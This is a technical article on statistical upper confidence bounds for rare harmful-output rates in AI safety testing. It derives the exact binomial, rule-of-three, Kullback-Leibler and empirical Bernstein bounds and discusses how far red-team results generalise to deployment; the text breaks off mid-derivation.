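# Kullback-Leibler and empirical Bernstein bounds on rare AI failure rates, and whether red-team tests can certify residual harm

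## What an upper bound on a failure rate says

Before an AI model goes into use, its developers and outside testers send it prompts and count the harmful answers. For the most serious kinds of harm, the count is often zero or close to zero, and the tester has to work out how high the true failure rate could still be. Statisticians use the test results to calculate an upper confidence bound, a ceiling on the true failure rate that holds with a stated level of confidence. Most of the theory is older than computing, and much of the practical advice comes from medicine, where surgeons and drug makers also have to interpret records with no failures.

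If a tester sends a model 1,000 prompts and finds no harmful output, the observed failure rate is zero. Zero is also the rate that makes this result most probable, but the true rate could be higher. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of passing the test (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). A model that fails once in 500 has a 14% chance, and one that fails once in 100 has about 4 chances in 100,000. The result is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but very little evidence against a rate of 0.1%. The upper bound lies between these two rates, and the evidence is strong enough to exclude any rate above it.

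### Trials and failure rates

A trial is one test with a recorded outcome. Usually it is one prompt and one answer, which a judge (a person or another model) labels harmful or not. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a trial drawn by a stated method ends in a harmful output.

The definition of p should include how samples are drawn, because p depends on that as well as on the model. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the rate for a single fixed prompt in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They send the same prompt repeatedly, so the only randomness is in the model's sampling of words. A tester who draws a fresh prompt each time measures a different rate, and the two rates can be far apart for the same model.

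Published results do not always distinguish failures per prompt from failures per response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so the per-response rate, which is closer to what users experience, cannot be calculated from it.

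The bounds below also need the trials to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Every trial must have the same failure probability, and the outcome of one must not affect another. A tester can meet these conditions by drawing prompts at random from a fixed source and running each in a fresh session. The tester should also choose the number of trials, n, beforehand, because the bounds don't cover a test that stops whenever the results look good.

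The last quantity is the allowed error, δ (delta), which is the largest chance the tester will accept that the upper bound falls below the true rate. It is usually set to 0.05, which gives "95% confidence". A one-sided bound uses all of δ for this error. A two-sided interval also gives a lower bound and splits δ between its ends, so its upper end is higher. The one-sided bound is the natural choice for a safety claim because only the upper bound matters.

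### The exact binomial bound

With i.i.d. trials the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, and the ceiling can come straight from it. The method is that of Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. After x failures in n trials, the one-sided upper bound U is the rate that solves

Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) · U^k · (1 − U)^(n − k) = δ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing x failures or fewer if the true rate were U. At any rate above U, a result this good would have a probability below δ, and the tester excludes that rate.

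The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the true rate is p, and let x₀ be the largest count whose ceiling is below p. (If there is no such count, the bound cannot fail.) The bound fails exactly when the test produces x₀ or fewer failures. If the true rate equaled the ceiling for x₀, this would happen with probability δ, by construction. Since p is higher than that ceiling, and a higher failure rate makes low counts less likely, the probability is below δ. MIT's course notes *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) prove the two-sided version the same way.

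The argument holds for any n, which is why the method is called exact. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) defines an exact method as one whose coverage, the fraction of repeated tests in which the bound holds, is at least 1 − δ whatever the true rate. Coverage can be well above 95%. With 1,000 trials, the lowest 95% upper bound the method can return is 0.30%, so the bound always holds for a model whose true rate is 0.1%. Exact intervals are wider than the best approximate ones, or need more trials to reach the same width, but some regulators require them.

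The approximations are least accurate when failures are few, which is when AI testers need them. The normal approximation, used in most introductory textbooks, gives the interval as the observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n). If a test finds no failures, both ends of this interval are zero. In simulations in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023), the nominal 95% interval covered the true rate only 85.8% of the time even when the expected number of failures was five. An interval based on Chernoff's inequality erred in the safe direction and was wider than necessary.

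For yes-or-no outcomes, the exact binomial bound is the standard for judging the Kullback-Leibler (KL) bound, which inverts Chernoff's inequality, and the empirical Bernstein bound, whose width depends on the sample variance. The exact bound does not apply directly to graded scores, such as a severity rating anywhere between 0 and 1, because those do not follow a binomial distribution.

### No failures: the rule of three

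When x is zero, the sum has a single term, the probability that all n trials come out clean:

(1 − U)^n = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this gives 0.299%, or about 1 in 334. Taking logarithms gives ln(1 − U) = ln(0.05)/n = −2.996/n. For small U the left side is nearly −U, so U ≈ 3/n, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". At 99% confidence the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

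Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to physicians in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (1983). Eypasch and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), applied it to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations without a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, the absence of injuries was compatible with a risk anywhere from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. They thought it premature, even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series. Drug-safety staff use the rule when a side effect does not appear in a trial, and regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

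The table applies the exact formula to clean AI tests of several sizes. Kaur calculates the rows for 520 and 2,100 prompts, the sizes of two public test sets. The last column gives the expected number of harmful outputs in a million queries if the true rate equaled the upper bound.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% ceiling | Rule of three | Expected harms per million at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 29,500 |
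| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 5,740 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 2,990 |
| 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% | 1,430 |
| 10,000 | 0.0300% | 0.0300% | 300 |
| 29,956 | 0.0100% | 0.0100% | 100 |

Running ten times as many trials without a failure makes the upper bound ten times lower. Failures raise it moderately. One harmful output in 1,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.47%, and two give 0.63%.

Dependence between trials can cause a much larger error in the bound. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 50 templates with 20 paraphrases each, and the paraphrases of a template always pass or fail together. The test then has only 50 independent trials, and the correct upper bound on the failure rate is 5.8%.

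A report should also state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided, though this makes a smaller difference. The two-sided formula for zero failures, which Nazeri and colleagues use, is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n). For 1,000 clean trials it gives 0.37%, compared with 0.30% for the one-sided bound. A tester has to choose between them before seeing the data. The MIT notes consider a tester who plans a two-sided interval, sees zero failures, and switches to the lower one-sided bound. With 20 trials and a nominal 99% interval, switching can lower coverage to 98.7% at some true failure rates, slightly below the guaranteed 99%.

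### What the 95% refers to

In the statement "at most 0.30% with 95% confidence", the 95% describes the procedure used to compute the ceiling. Over many valid tests, ceilings computed this way will be at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, provided that every assumption behind them is correct. The statement does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.30%, because the true rate of a given model is either below the ceiling or above it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists this among 25 common misreadings.

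The mistake is very common, among researchers too. In a review of 55 studies, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, describe a Dutch survey that showed 562 students and researchers six false statements about a confidence interval. Only about 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made next to no difference. (Later critics had objections to the questionnaire, but surveys with other designs found much the same trouble.)

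Calculating a probability for this particular model also requires a prior distribution, which states how probable the various failure rates were before the test. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data. With zero failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, using a contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, while a prior built around the older agent's known risk of 0.15% gives a 95% point of 0.11%. Even priors that statisticians use to express ignorance give different results. For 1,000 prompts with no failures, the 95% point is 0.30% with a flat prior and 0.19% with the equally standard Jeffreys prior.

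Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should openly state what they know and include it in the prior. That is good advice for a drug with a well-studied predecessor, but it is harder to follow for a new AI model. The developer, the regulator and the critic may start from very different priors, and the developer has an interest in one that favors a low failure rate. Analysts can avoid this disagreement by using a confidence bound to answer a narrower question.

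### From a rate to a number of harms

A model that fails at a ceiling rate of 1 in 10,000 will produce 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100 harmful outputs on average over a million queries. The tester needs 29,956 trials without a failure to establish that ceiling. The ceiling from the 1,000-prompt test allows about 3,000 harmful outputs over the same number of queries.

These are upper bounds on the expected number of harms, and the actual number will vary around its expectation. If queries fail independently at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a million queries will usually produce between 80 and 120 harmful outputs. The difference between expected and actual numbers matters more when the numbers are small. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that a prediction of at most three failures in a second run of n trials has between 87.5% and 93.75%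 confidence, which is less than 95%. Some users of the rule of three have taken it to mean this prediction, for which the paper suggests a "rule of four" instead.

The ceiling is also not a forecast, because the 1,000 clean prompts are compatible with 3,000 harmful outputs per million as well as with none. Using it as a best guess, for instance to weigh expected harm against expected benefit, would be a mistake.

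### The tested rate and the deployed rate

The step from 1,000 prompts to a million queries relied on the assumption that the queries resemble the prompts. The test prompts follow a distribution Q, and the prompts the model receives in use follow a distribution P. The formulas above bound the failure rate under Q, but a regulator or user wants to know the residual harm rate, which is the failure rate under P that remains after all safeguards and fixes.

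The failure rate under the test distribution Q and the rate under the deployment distribution P can differ by any amount. Suppose the tester draws only short English questions, while a tenth of real use consists of long conversations, in which the model gives a harmful answer half the time. If it never fails on anything else, the deployed failure rate is 5%. The test will find no failures however long it runs, and the upper bound will fall from 0.3% to 0.03% and then 0.003%, all valid for Q. Kaur states the general result that, unless some assumption links P to Q, zero failures on draws from Q put no upper bound on the failure rate under P. In red-team campaigns, where people or programs hunt for failures and choose each prompt based on the last answer, there may be no fixed Q.

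An upper confidence bound is a certified ceiling only if it limits the residual harm rate and someone has stated and defended its assumptions. Two separate questions therefore apply to any figure like the 0.30% above. The first is how tight the bound on the tested rate is, which depends on the number of trials, the number of failures and the choice of formula. The second is whether the tested rate is the deployed rate, or whether an argument ties one to the other, and more draws from Q cannot answer it.

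## The Kullback-Leibler bound, derived

Herman Chernoff published the inequality behind the KL bound in 1952. For yes-or-no outcomes, the KL bound is never lower than the exact binomial bound, and it equals that bound when a test finds no failures. But the KL bound also covers graded scores, and simple algebra shows how it depends on the numbers of trials and failures.

### The divergence between two failure rates

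For two failure rates a and b, the binary KL divergence is

kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. It measures how strongly each trial, on average, counts against a true rate of b when the observed rate is a. Suppose a model fails 5 times in 10,000 trials, an observed rate of 0.05%. That record is more probable if the true rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%, and the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(10,000 × kl(0.0005, 0.001)), or about 4.6.

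The divergence is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. The order of the rates matters, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, kl(0, 0.001) is only about 0.001, since a model that fails once in 1,000 trials will usually pass a short test, but kl(0.001, 0) is infinite, since a single failure rules out a rate of zero. Seldin (2026) shows in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that if the true rate is p, the probability of exactly k failures in n trials is at most exp(−n·kl(k/n, p)) and at least that number divided by n + 1.

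### From Chernoff's inequality to a ceiling

Let X₁ to Xₙ be the test outcomes, each between 0 and 1, with true mean p and observed mean p̂. For yes-or-no outcomes, p is the failure rate. An upper bound on p fails when p̂ is too far below p, so the proof has to limit the probability of this. For any level a below p, the following steps limit the probability that p̂ is at or below a. This is the standard proof in Gerbessiotis (2025), *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds*, and Mulzer (2018), *Five Proofs of Chernoff's Bound with Applications*.

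1. Take any t > 0 and write S for the sum of the outcomes. Then p̂ ≤ a exactly when e^(−tS) ≥ e^(−tna).
2. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. So P(p̂ ≤ a) ≤ e^(tna) · E[e^(−tS)], where E denotes the mean.
3. Because the trials are independent, E[e^(−tS)] is the product of the n separate means E[e^(−tXᵢ)]. As a function of t, each of these is a moment generating function.
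4. The curve e^(−tx) is convex, so between x = 0 and x = 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints: e^(−tx) ≤ 1 − x + x·e^(−t). Taking means gives E[e^(−tXᵢ)] ≤ 1 − p + p·e^(−t), with equality for yes-or-no outcomes.
5. The probability is therefore at most [e^(ta) · (1 − p + p·e^(−t))]^n for every t > 0. Calculus gives the best choice, e^(−t) = a(1 − p)/(p(1 − a)), and substituting it yields

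P(p̂ ≤ a) ≤ exp(−n·kl(a, p)).

This is Chernoff's inequality for the lower tail. To turn it into a ceiling, let L = ln(1/δ), which is 2.996 for δ = 0.05, and define the KL bound as the largest u for which

n·kl(p̂, u) ≤ L.

The bound falls below the true rate only if p̂ is below p and n·kl(p̂, p) is greater than L. The divergence rises as p̂ falls further below p, so this happens only when p̂ is below the level a < p at which n·kl(a, p) = L. (If no such level exists, the bound cannot fail.) By Chernoff's inequality, the probability that p̂ is below a is at most e^(−L) = δ.

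For yes-or-no outcomes, the bound is also the highest rate at which the observed record is at least 1/20 as probable as it is at the best-fitting rate.

Some published versions of the bound replace L with a larger term. Foong, Bruinsma and Burt (2022), in *A Note on the Chernoff Bound for Random Variables*, show that a proof through the two-sided inequality gives ln(2/δ), and that a direct one-sided proof removes the 2. Learning theorists often use ln(2√n/δ), which they need for bounds that cover a whole family of prediction rules. A tester with one model doesn't need this term, which would raise the ceiling after 10,000 clean trials from 0.030% to 0.083%.

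Several people contributed to the inequality. Chernoff's *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (1952) compares statistical tests that reject a hypothesis when a sum of observations is too low. The convexity step goes back to Wassily Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted 1994), which treats sums of bounded variables. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) traces the exponential method to Bernstein in 1924 and suggests that his name would suit all these inequalities better.

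### Zero failures and five failures

With no failures, p̂ is 0 and kl(0, u) = −ln(1 − u). The ceiling then solves −n·ln(1 − u) = ln(1/δ), which is equivalent to the exact binomial bound's equation, (1 − u)^n = δ, so the two bounds are identical. The proof gives the exact bound in this case because t can grow without limit. As t grows, e^(−tS) approaches 1 if there are no failures and 0 if there are any, so its mean approaches the exact probability of no failures.

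When there are failures, the equation has no closed-form solution, but n·kl(p̂, u) rises steadily as u moves above p̂, so repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer (bisection) finds it. With 5 failures in 10,000 trials, the quantity is 0 at u = 0.05% and 8.08 at u = 0.20%, so the u that gives 2.996 lies between them. The midpoint, 0.125%, gives 2.92, slightly too low. The next midpoints, 0.1625%, 0.144% and 0.134%, give 5.36, 4.10 and 3.50, all too high. After ten halvings the remaining interval is less than 0.0002 percentage points wide, and the ceiling is 0.126%.

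The exact binomial bound for the same data is lower, at 0.105%, because the Kullback-Leibler proof uses Markov's inequality. The proof replaces a step function, which is 1 for up to five failures and 0 for more, with an exponential curve that lies above it on both sides of the step. This overstates the probability of seeing so few failures. At a true rate of 0.126%, a tester would expect 12.6 failures. Chernoff's inequality limits the probability of five or fewer to 5%, but the actual probability is 1.4%. According to Seldin, the probability of exactly k failures is close to the Chernoff bound, exp(−n·kl(k/n, p)), multiplied by √(n/(2πk(n − k))), which is about 0.18 for k = 5. Exactly five failures therefore have a probability of about 0.9%, and zero to four failures add another 0.5%.

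So a tester who asks for 95% confidence gets a ceiling that would hold 98.6% of the time at that rate. Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, call the exact binomial calculation "slightly tighter". With five failures in 10,000 trials, the KL ceiling is 20% higher than the exact ceiling of 0.105%, and the tester would need about 12,000 trials with the same five failures to bring it down to that level. With 50 failures in 10,000, the gap is about 10%. Ordinary statistical software computes the exact bound, so there is little reason to accept even the smaller gap for yes-or-no outcomes.

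### Two simpler formulas

Two approximations to the KL bound avoid the numerical search, and they show why rare failures allow such low ceilings. Both follow from an argument in Kakade's lecture notes, *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds*. Hold u fixed and treat kl(a, u) as a function of a. At a = u its value and its slope are both zero, and its second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)), the reciprocal of the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate a. By Taylor's theorem,

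kl(p̂, u) = (u − p̂)² / (2v),

where v is the variance a(1 − a) at some rate a between p̂ and u. Any upper limit on v gives a ceiling that is easier to compute.

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is never more than 1/4. Putting in that limit gives Pinsker's inequality, kl(p̂, u) ≥ 2(u − p̂)², and combining it with n·kl(p̂, u) ≤ L gives

u ≤ p̂ + √(L/(2n)).

This is Hoeffding's inequality written as an upper bound on the failure rate. It is simple, but its margin above p̂ is the same whether the model fails in half the trials or in none. The margin is wide enough for a variance of 1/4, which is the variance when a model fails half the time. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the variance is only about 0.001, or 250 times smaller.

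A better limit for rare failures is v ≤ u, which holds because a(1 − a) is at most a, and a is at most u. It gives kl(p̂, u) ≥ (u − p̂)²/(2u), a refined form of Pinsker's inequality. Solving the resulting quadratic for u gives

u ≤ p̂ + L/n + √(2p̂L/n + L²/n²) ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂L/n) + 2L/n.

The last step uses the fact that the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots. If the test finds k failures in n trials, p̂ = k/n and the ceiling is (k + √(2kL) + 2L)/n. For a fixed small k, running ten times as many trials divides the ceiling by ten, while Hoeffding's margin shrinks only by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2. If failures occur at a steady rate, k grows with n, the √(2kL) term dominates the margin above p̂, and that margin also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

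| Result | Exact binomial | KL bound | p̂ + √(2p̂L/n) + 2L/n | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.060% | 1.22% |
| 5 failures in 10,000 | 0.105% | 0.126% | 0.165% | 1.27% |
| 50 failures in 10,000 | 0.63% | 0.69% | 0.73% | 1.72% |
| 5 failures in 100,000 | 0.0105% | 0.0126% | 0.0165% | 0.39% |

Hoeffding's inequality works poorly for rare harms. To establish a ceiling of 0.1%, it needs 1.5 million trials without a failure, while the KL bound needs 2,995. The refined formula is much closer to the KL bound, although with zero failures its ceiling is twice the one given by the rule of three. Hoeffding's inequality and the refined formula are useful for planning a test or reading a proof, but a tester reporting a result should solve for the KL bound itself, which is never higher than either.

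### A fixed number of trials

The proof assumes that the tester chose n in advance and computes the ceiling once. A similar formula appears in research on bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as medical treatments, and tries to maximize its total payoff. *Kullback–Leibler Upper Confidence Bounds for Optimal Sequential Allocation* (Cappé, Garivier and colleagues, 2013) describes the KL-UCB rule, in which the algorithm computes a KL upper bound for each option in every round and picks the option with the highest bound.

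KL-UCB replaces the threshold L with ln t + 3 ln ln t, where t is the number of rounds so far. At t = 10,000 this is 15.9, compared with 3.0 for a single 95% ceiling. The threshold has to grow because the algorithm recomputes its bounds every round, and because the number of trials of each option depends on earlier results. Cappé and colleagues also give an inequality for a random number of trials, which requires a threshold of about 8.3 for 95% confidence with up to 10,000 trials. A tester who has fixed n can use L, but one who might stop early needs a larger threshold.

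### Trials with different failure probabilities

The trials must be independent, because step 3 turns the mean of a product into a product of means, but they don't have to be identically distributed. Suppose trial i has its own failure probability pᵢ, and let p̄ be the average of these probabilities. After step 4, the product has a factor 1 − pᵢ(1 − e^(−t)) for each trial. These factors are non-negative, so by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, their product is at most their average raised to the power n. This equals (1 − p̄(1 − e^(−t)))^n, the expression for n identical trials with failure probability p̄. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the KL bound limits p̄.

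The probability that a test has zero failures is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is at most (1 − p̄)^n. For a given average p̄, differences between prompts can therefore only make zero failures less likely. If each of 1,000 prompts fails with probability 0.1%, the test has zero failures 37% of the time. If 999 prompts never fail and one always does, the average is the same but the test always has a failure.

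The exact binomial bound needs more care when failure probabilities differ between trials. Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, found several papers that wrongly assumed the one-sided exact bounds always cover the average probability. A 95% upper bound needs a correction only when all trials but one fail, which makes no difference to a safety test. The lower bound needs a correction after a single failure, and without it coverage can drop to about 94.9%. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, derive optimal intervals for the same problem from a theorem Hoeffding proved in 1956. The theorem implies that, for a given average, a low failure count is most likely when all trials have the same failure probability, provided the count is at least one below its expected value.

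This matters for AI testing because many testers run a fixed list of prompts, once each, instead of drawing prompts at random. If the sessions are independent, the ceiling limits the average failure probability over that list, which is the failure rate for a user who picks a prompt from it at random. It does not apply to each prompt separately. If one prompt among 1,000 produced a harmful answer 95% of the time and the others never failed, the test would still find no failures in one run out of 20. The ceiling also does not limit the rate on prompts outside the list. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, every pᵢ is 0 or 1, so the observed rate equals the list's average and no bound is needed.

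A tester can also draw prompts at random from a larger bank, and the ceiling then limits the failure rate over the whole bank. The same ceiling holds when the tester draws without replacement, even though the draws are then not independent because each prompt can appear only once. Seldin cites Hoeffding's result that the mean of any continuous convex function of the sum, such as the exponential in step 2, is no larger without replacement than with it.

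### Graded scores

The KL bound also holds for graded scores between 0 and 1, as Foong and colleagues prove, and it then limits the mean score. Step 4 covers this case because, among all such scores with the same mean, yes-or-no scores have the largest moment generating function. A bound that holds for them therefore holds for the others too. A tester who uses another scale, such as 0 to 10, must first divide the scores by the maximum.

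Unlike a failure rate, the mean score depends on how severe the failures are as well as how often they occur. A mean of 0.01 could come from 100 answers of which one has the highest severity and the rest are harmless, or from 100 answers that are each very slightly harmful. A tester who cares about answers above some severity would do better to label each answer as above or below that level and use the exact binomial bound.

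The KL bound can also be much too high for graded scores, because it uses the mean and ignores how the scores vary. Suppose one tester gives all 1,000 answers a score of 0.1, and another gives 100 answers a score of 1 and the rest 0. Both means are 0.1, so both ceilings are about 0.125, even though the second tester's scores vary as much as scores with that mean can. A bound that uses the sample variance can give the first tester a lower ceiling.

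## The empirical Bernstein bound, derived

The empirical Bernstein bound uses both the sample mean and the sample variance, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. It therefore gives different ceilings for the two testers who each had 1,000 scores averaging 0.1. If every answer scored 0.1, the ceiling on the true mean is 0.109, compared with about 0.125 from the KL bound. If 100 answers scored 1 and the rest 0, the ceiling is 0.134, which is worse than the KL ceiling.

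### Bernstein's inequality with a known variance

Suppose the tester already knows σ², the variance of a single outcome. Bernstein's inequality then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2σ²L/n) + L/(3n),

where L = ln(1/δ) as before. The proof in Seldin's textbook follows the same route as Chernoff's but puts a different limit on the moment generating function.

1. Let Z = p − X be the amount by which an outcome falls short of the true mean. Z has mean 0 and variance σ², and it is never more than 1.
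2. For λ between 0 and 3, expand e^(λZ) as 1 + λZ + λ²Z²/2 + λ³Z³/6 + … If Z is positive, each term after the squared one is at most λ/3 times the term before it. The squared term and everything after it therefore add up to at most λ²Z²/(2(1 − λ/3)). The same limit holds when Z is negative.
3. Take means. The term λZ vanishes because Z has mean 0, and Z² becomes σ². So E[e^(λZ)] is at most 1 + λ²σ²/(2(1 − λ/3)), which is at most exp(λ²σ²/(2(1 − λ/3))).
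4. Markov's inequality and independence give P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−n[λε − λ²σ²/(2(1 − λ/3))]). Choosing the best λ and setting the right side equal to δ yields ε = √(2σ²L/n) + L/(3n).

This proof uses the variance in step 3, where the proof of the KL bound used only the mean. When σ² is small, the mean of e^(λZ) stays close to 1 even for a large λ, so we can use a large λ to show that a big shortfall is very unlikely.

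At the largest possible variance, 1/4, the square-root term equals Hoeffding's margin, which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 trials. The term is proportional to σ, so if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, a tenth of the maximum, it falls to 0.39 points. The last term adds another 0.1. (Bennett's inequality is slightly sharper than Bernstein's, but it has no closed-form solution for the ceiling, as *Intrinsic-dimension empirical Bernstein inequalities for bounded self-adjoint operators* (2026) notes.)

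### Replacing the variance with an estimate

Testers rarely know σ². The obvious substitute is the sample variance,

V = Σ(Xᵢ − p̂)²/(n − 1),

which equals σ² on average over repeated tests. But a tester can't simply put V into Bernstein's inequality. After 1,000 trials without a failure, V is zero and the formula would give a ceiling of 0.1%. A model that fails once in 500 has a 14% chance of passing such a test, and whenever it passes, this ceiling is too low. The allowed error was 5%.

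Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, added an allowance for the error in V. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had already proved a similar bound, with a slightly worse constant, to analyze bandit algorithms.

The proof begins with an upper bound on the standard deviation σ. Changing a single outcome can lower nV by at most 1, and the squares of the n possible reductions add up to at most n/(n − 1) times nV. Maurer had shown earlier that a quantity with these two properties rarely falls far below its mean. Here his result gives

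P(σ² − V > s) ≤ exp(−(n − 1)s²/(2σ²)).

Setting the right side equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, σ² exceeds V by at most σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). This is a quadratic inequality in σ, and completing the square gives

σ ≤ √V + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

The ceiling now depends on both Bernstein's inequality and this bound on σ, and either could fail. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their separate failure probabilities. Allowing each a failure probability of δ/2 therefore keeps the total at or below δ, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ) in both. For δ = 0.05, this larger logarithm, which we call M, is 3.689, compared with 2.996 for L.

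We now substitute the upper bound on σ into Bernstein's inequality. The term σ√(2M/n) becomes √(2VM/n) + √(2M/(n − 1)) · √(2M/n), where the product is at most 2M/(n − 1). The last term of Bernstein's inequality, M/(3n), is at most M/(3(n − 1)). These two bounds add up to 7M/(3(n − 1)), the last term of the theorem.

The work on σ makes the bound tighter. Seldin assigns his students a simpler proof, which applies Hoeffding's inequality to the variance estimate, but after 1,000 trials without a failure its upper bound on the failure rate is 2.2%.

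### The additive term

Maurer and Pontil's upper bound for the same 1,000 failure-free trials is 0.86%. Both p̂ and V are zero, so only the additive term remains, which is 7 × 3.689/(3 × 999) = 0.0086. The exact binomial upper bound is 0.30%.

Six-sevenths of the additive term comes from having to estimate the variance. Even when V is zero, the upper bound on σ is 0.086, which for yes-or-no outcomes corresponds to a failure rate of 0.74%. An exact binomial calculation with the same error allowance, δ/2, would limit the failure rate to 0.37%, so the general bound on σ allows a failure rate about twice as high as necessary in this case.

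Every valid bound needs an additive term. Suppose a fraction q of a model's answers score 1 and the rest score 0.1. If q is just under 0.299%, a tester who samples 1,000 answers has a slightly better than 5% chance of seeing only scores of 0.1. The true mean is then about 0.1027, so any valid 95% ceiling for those data must be at least that high. Maurer and Pontil's ceiling is 0.1086, so its margin above 0.1 is about three times the minimum.

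The additive term shrinks as 1/n and the variance term as 1/√n, so the additive term matters most in small tests. At 95% confidence, the two are equal when nV is about 10. For scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, that is about 4,000 trials. For rare yes-or-no failures, nV is close to the number of failures, so the additive term is larger in any test that finds fewer than about ten failures.

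### What the sample variance adds

For yes-or-no outcomes, measuring the variance adds no information. With k failures in n trials,

V = k(n − k)/(n(n − 1)),

so every test with 5 failures in 10,000 has the same V. When failures are few, V is close to k/n, and the ceiling is close to (k + √(2kM) + 7M/3)/n. This has the same form as the simplified version of the KL bound, (k + √(2kL) + 2L)/n, but its constants are larger, so the ceiling is higher.

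For graded scores, by contrast, X can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then X² is at most X, so the variance is at most p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with the same mean. The difference is the mean of X(1 − X), which is zero if all scores are 0 or 1 and grows as scores move toward the middle of the scale. This difference can be estimated using V, but not from the average score alone. The same is true of weighted outcomes, for which *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) draws on Maurer and Pontil's theorem.

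The theorem also covers independent trials with different means, such as tests on a fixed list of prompts. Differences between the prompts increase V on average, so the ceiling on the average score remains valid but tends to be higher.

### Smaller constants and sharper variance bounds

Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, replaced n − 1 with n in the additive term for tests of at least five trials. This lowers the ceiling for 1,000 clean trials from 0.8616% to 0.8607%. One step of their proof is off by 1/(n − 1)³ when exactly one trial fails. The error is tiny, but the improvement is too, so keeping n − 1 barely raises the ceiling.

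A larger improvement is possible in the bound on σ. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, point out that the earlier argument in effect replaces the variance of the squared deviations, (X − p)², with σ², which is always at least as large. They instead estimate the variance of the squared deviations from the data. In large samples their interval for σ² is at most half as wide as Maurer and Pontil's, and it was also narrower in simulations with three distributions. After a clean test, however, the advantage disappears, because their recommended settings cap a tuning parameter at 1/2. The cap keeps the upper bound on the variance at 2 ln(1/δ)/n or more, which is almost exactly what the older method gives.

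They also note that a careful, uneven split of δ makes Maurer and Pontil's bound as narrow as Bernstein's in very large samples. For instance, allowing an error probability of 0.005 for σ and 0.045 for the mean reduces the variance term by 8%, but raises the ceiling for 1,000 clean trials from 0.86% to 0.91%. An uneven split therefore helps in large tests with widely varying scores but loosens the bound when failures are rare.

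### Bounds without a separate variance estimate

The "unexpected Bernstein" inequality, which Seldin traces to Fan and colleagues, avoids the split of δ. It bounds the mean in one step from p̂ and the average squared outcome, ŝ:

p ≤ p̂ + ŝ · (−λ − ln(1 − λ))/λ + L/(λn).

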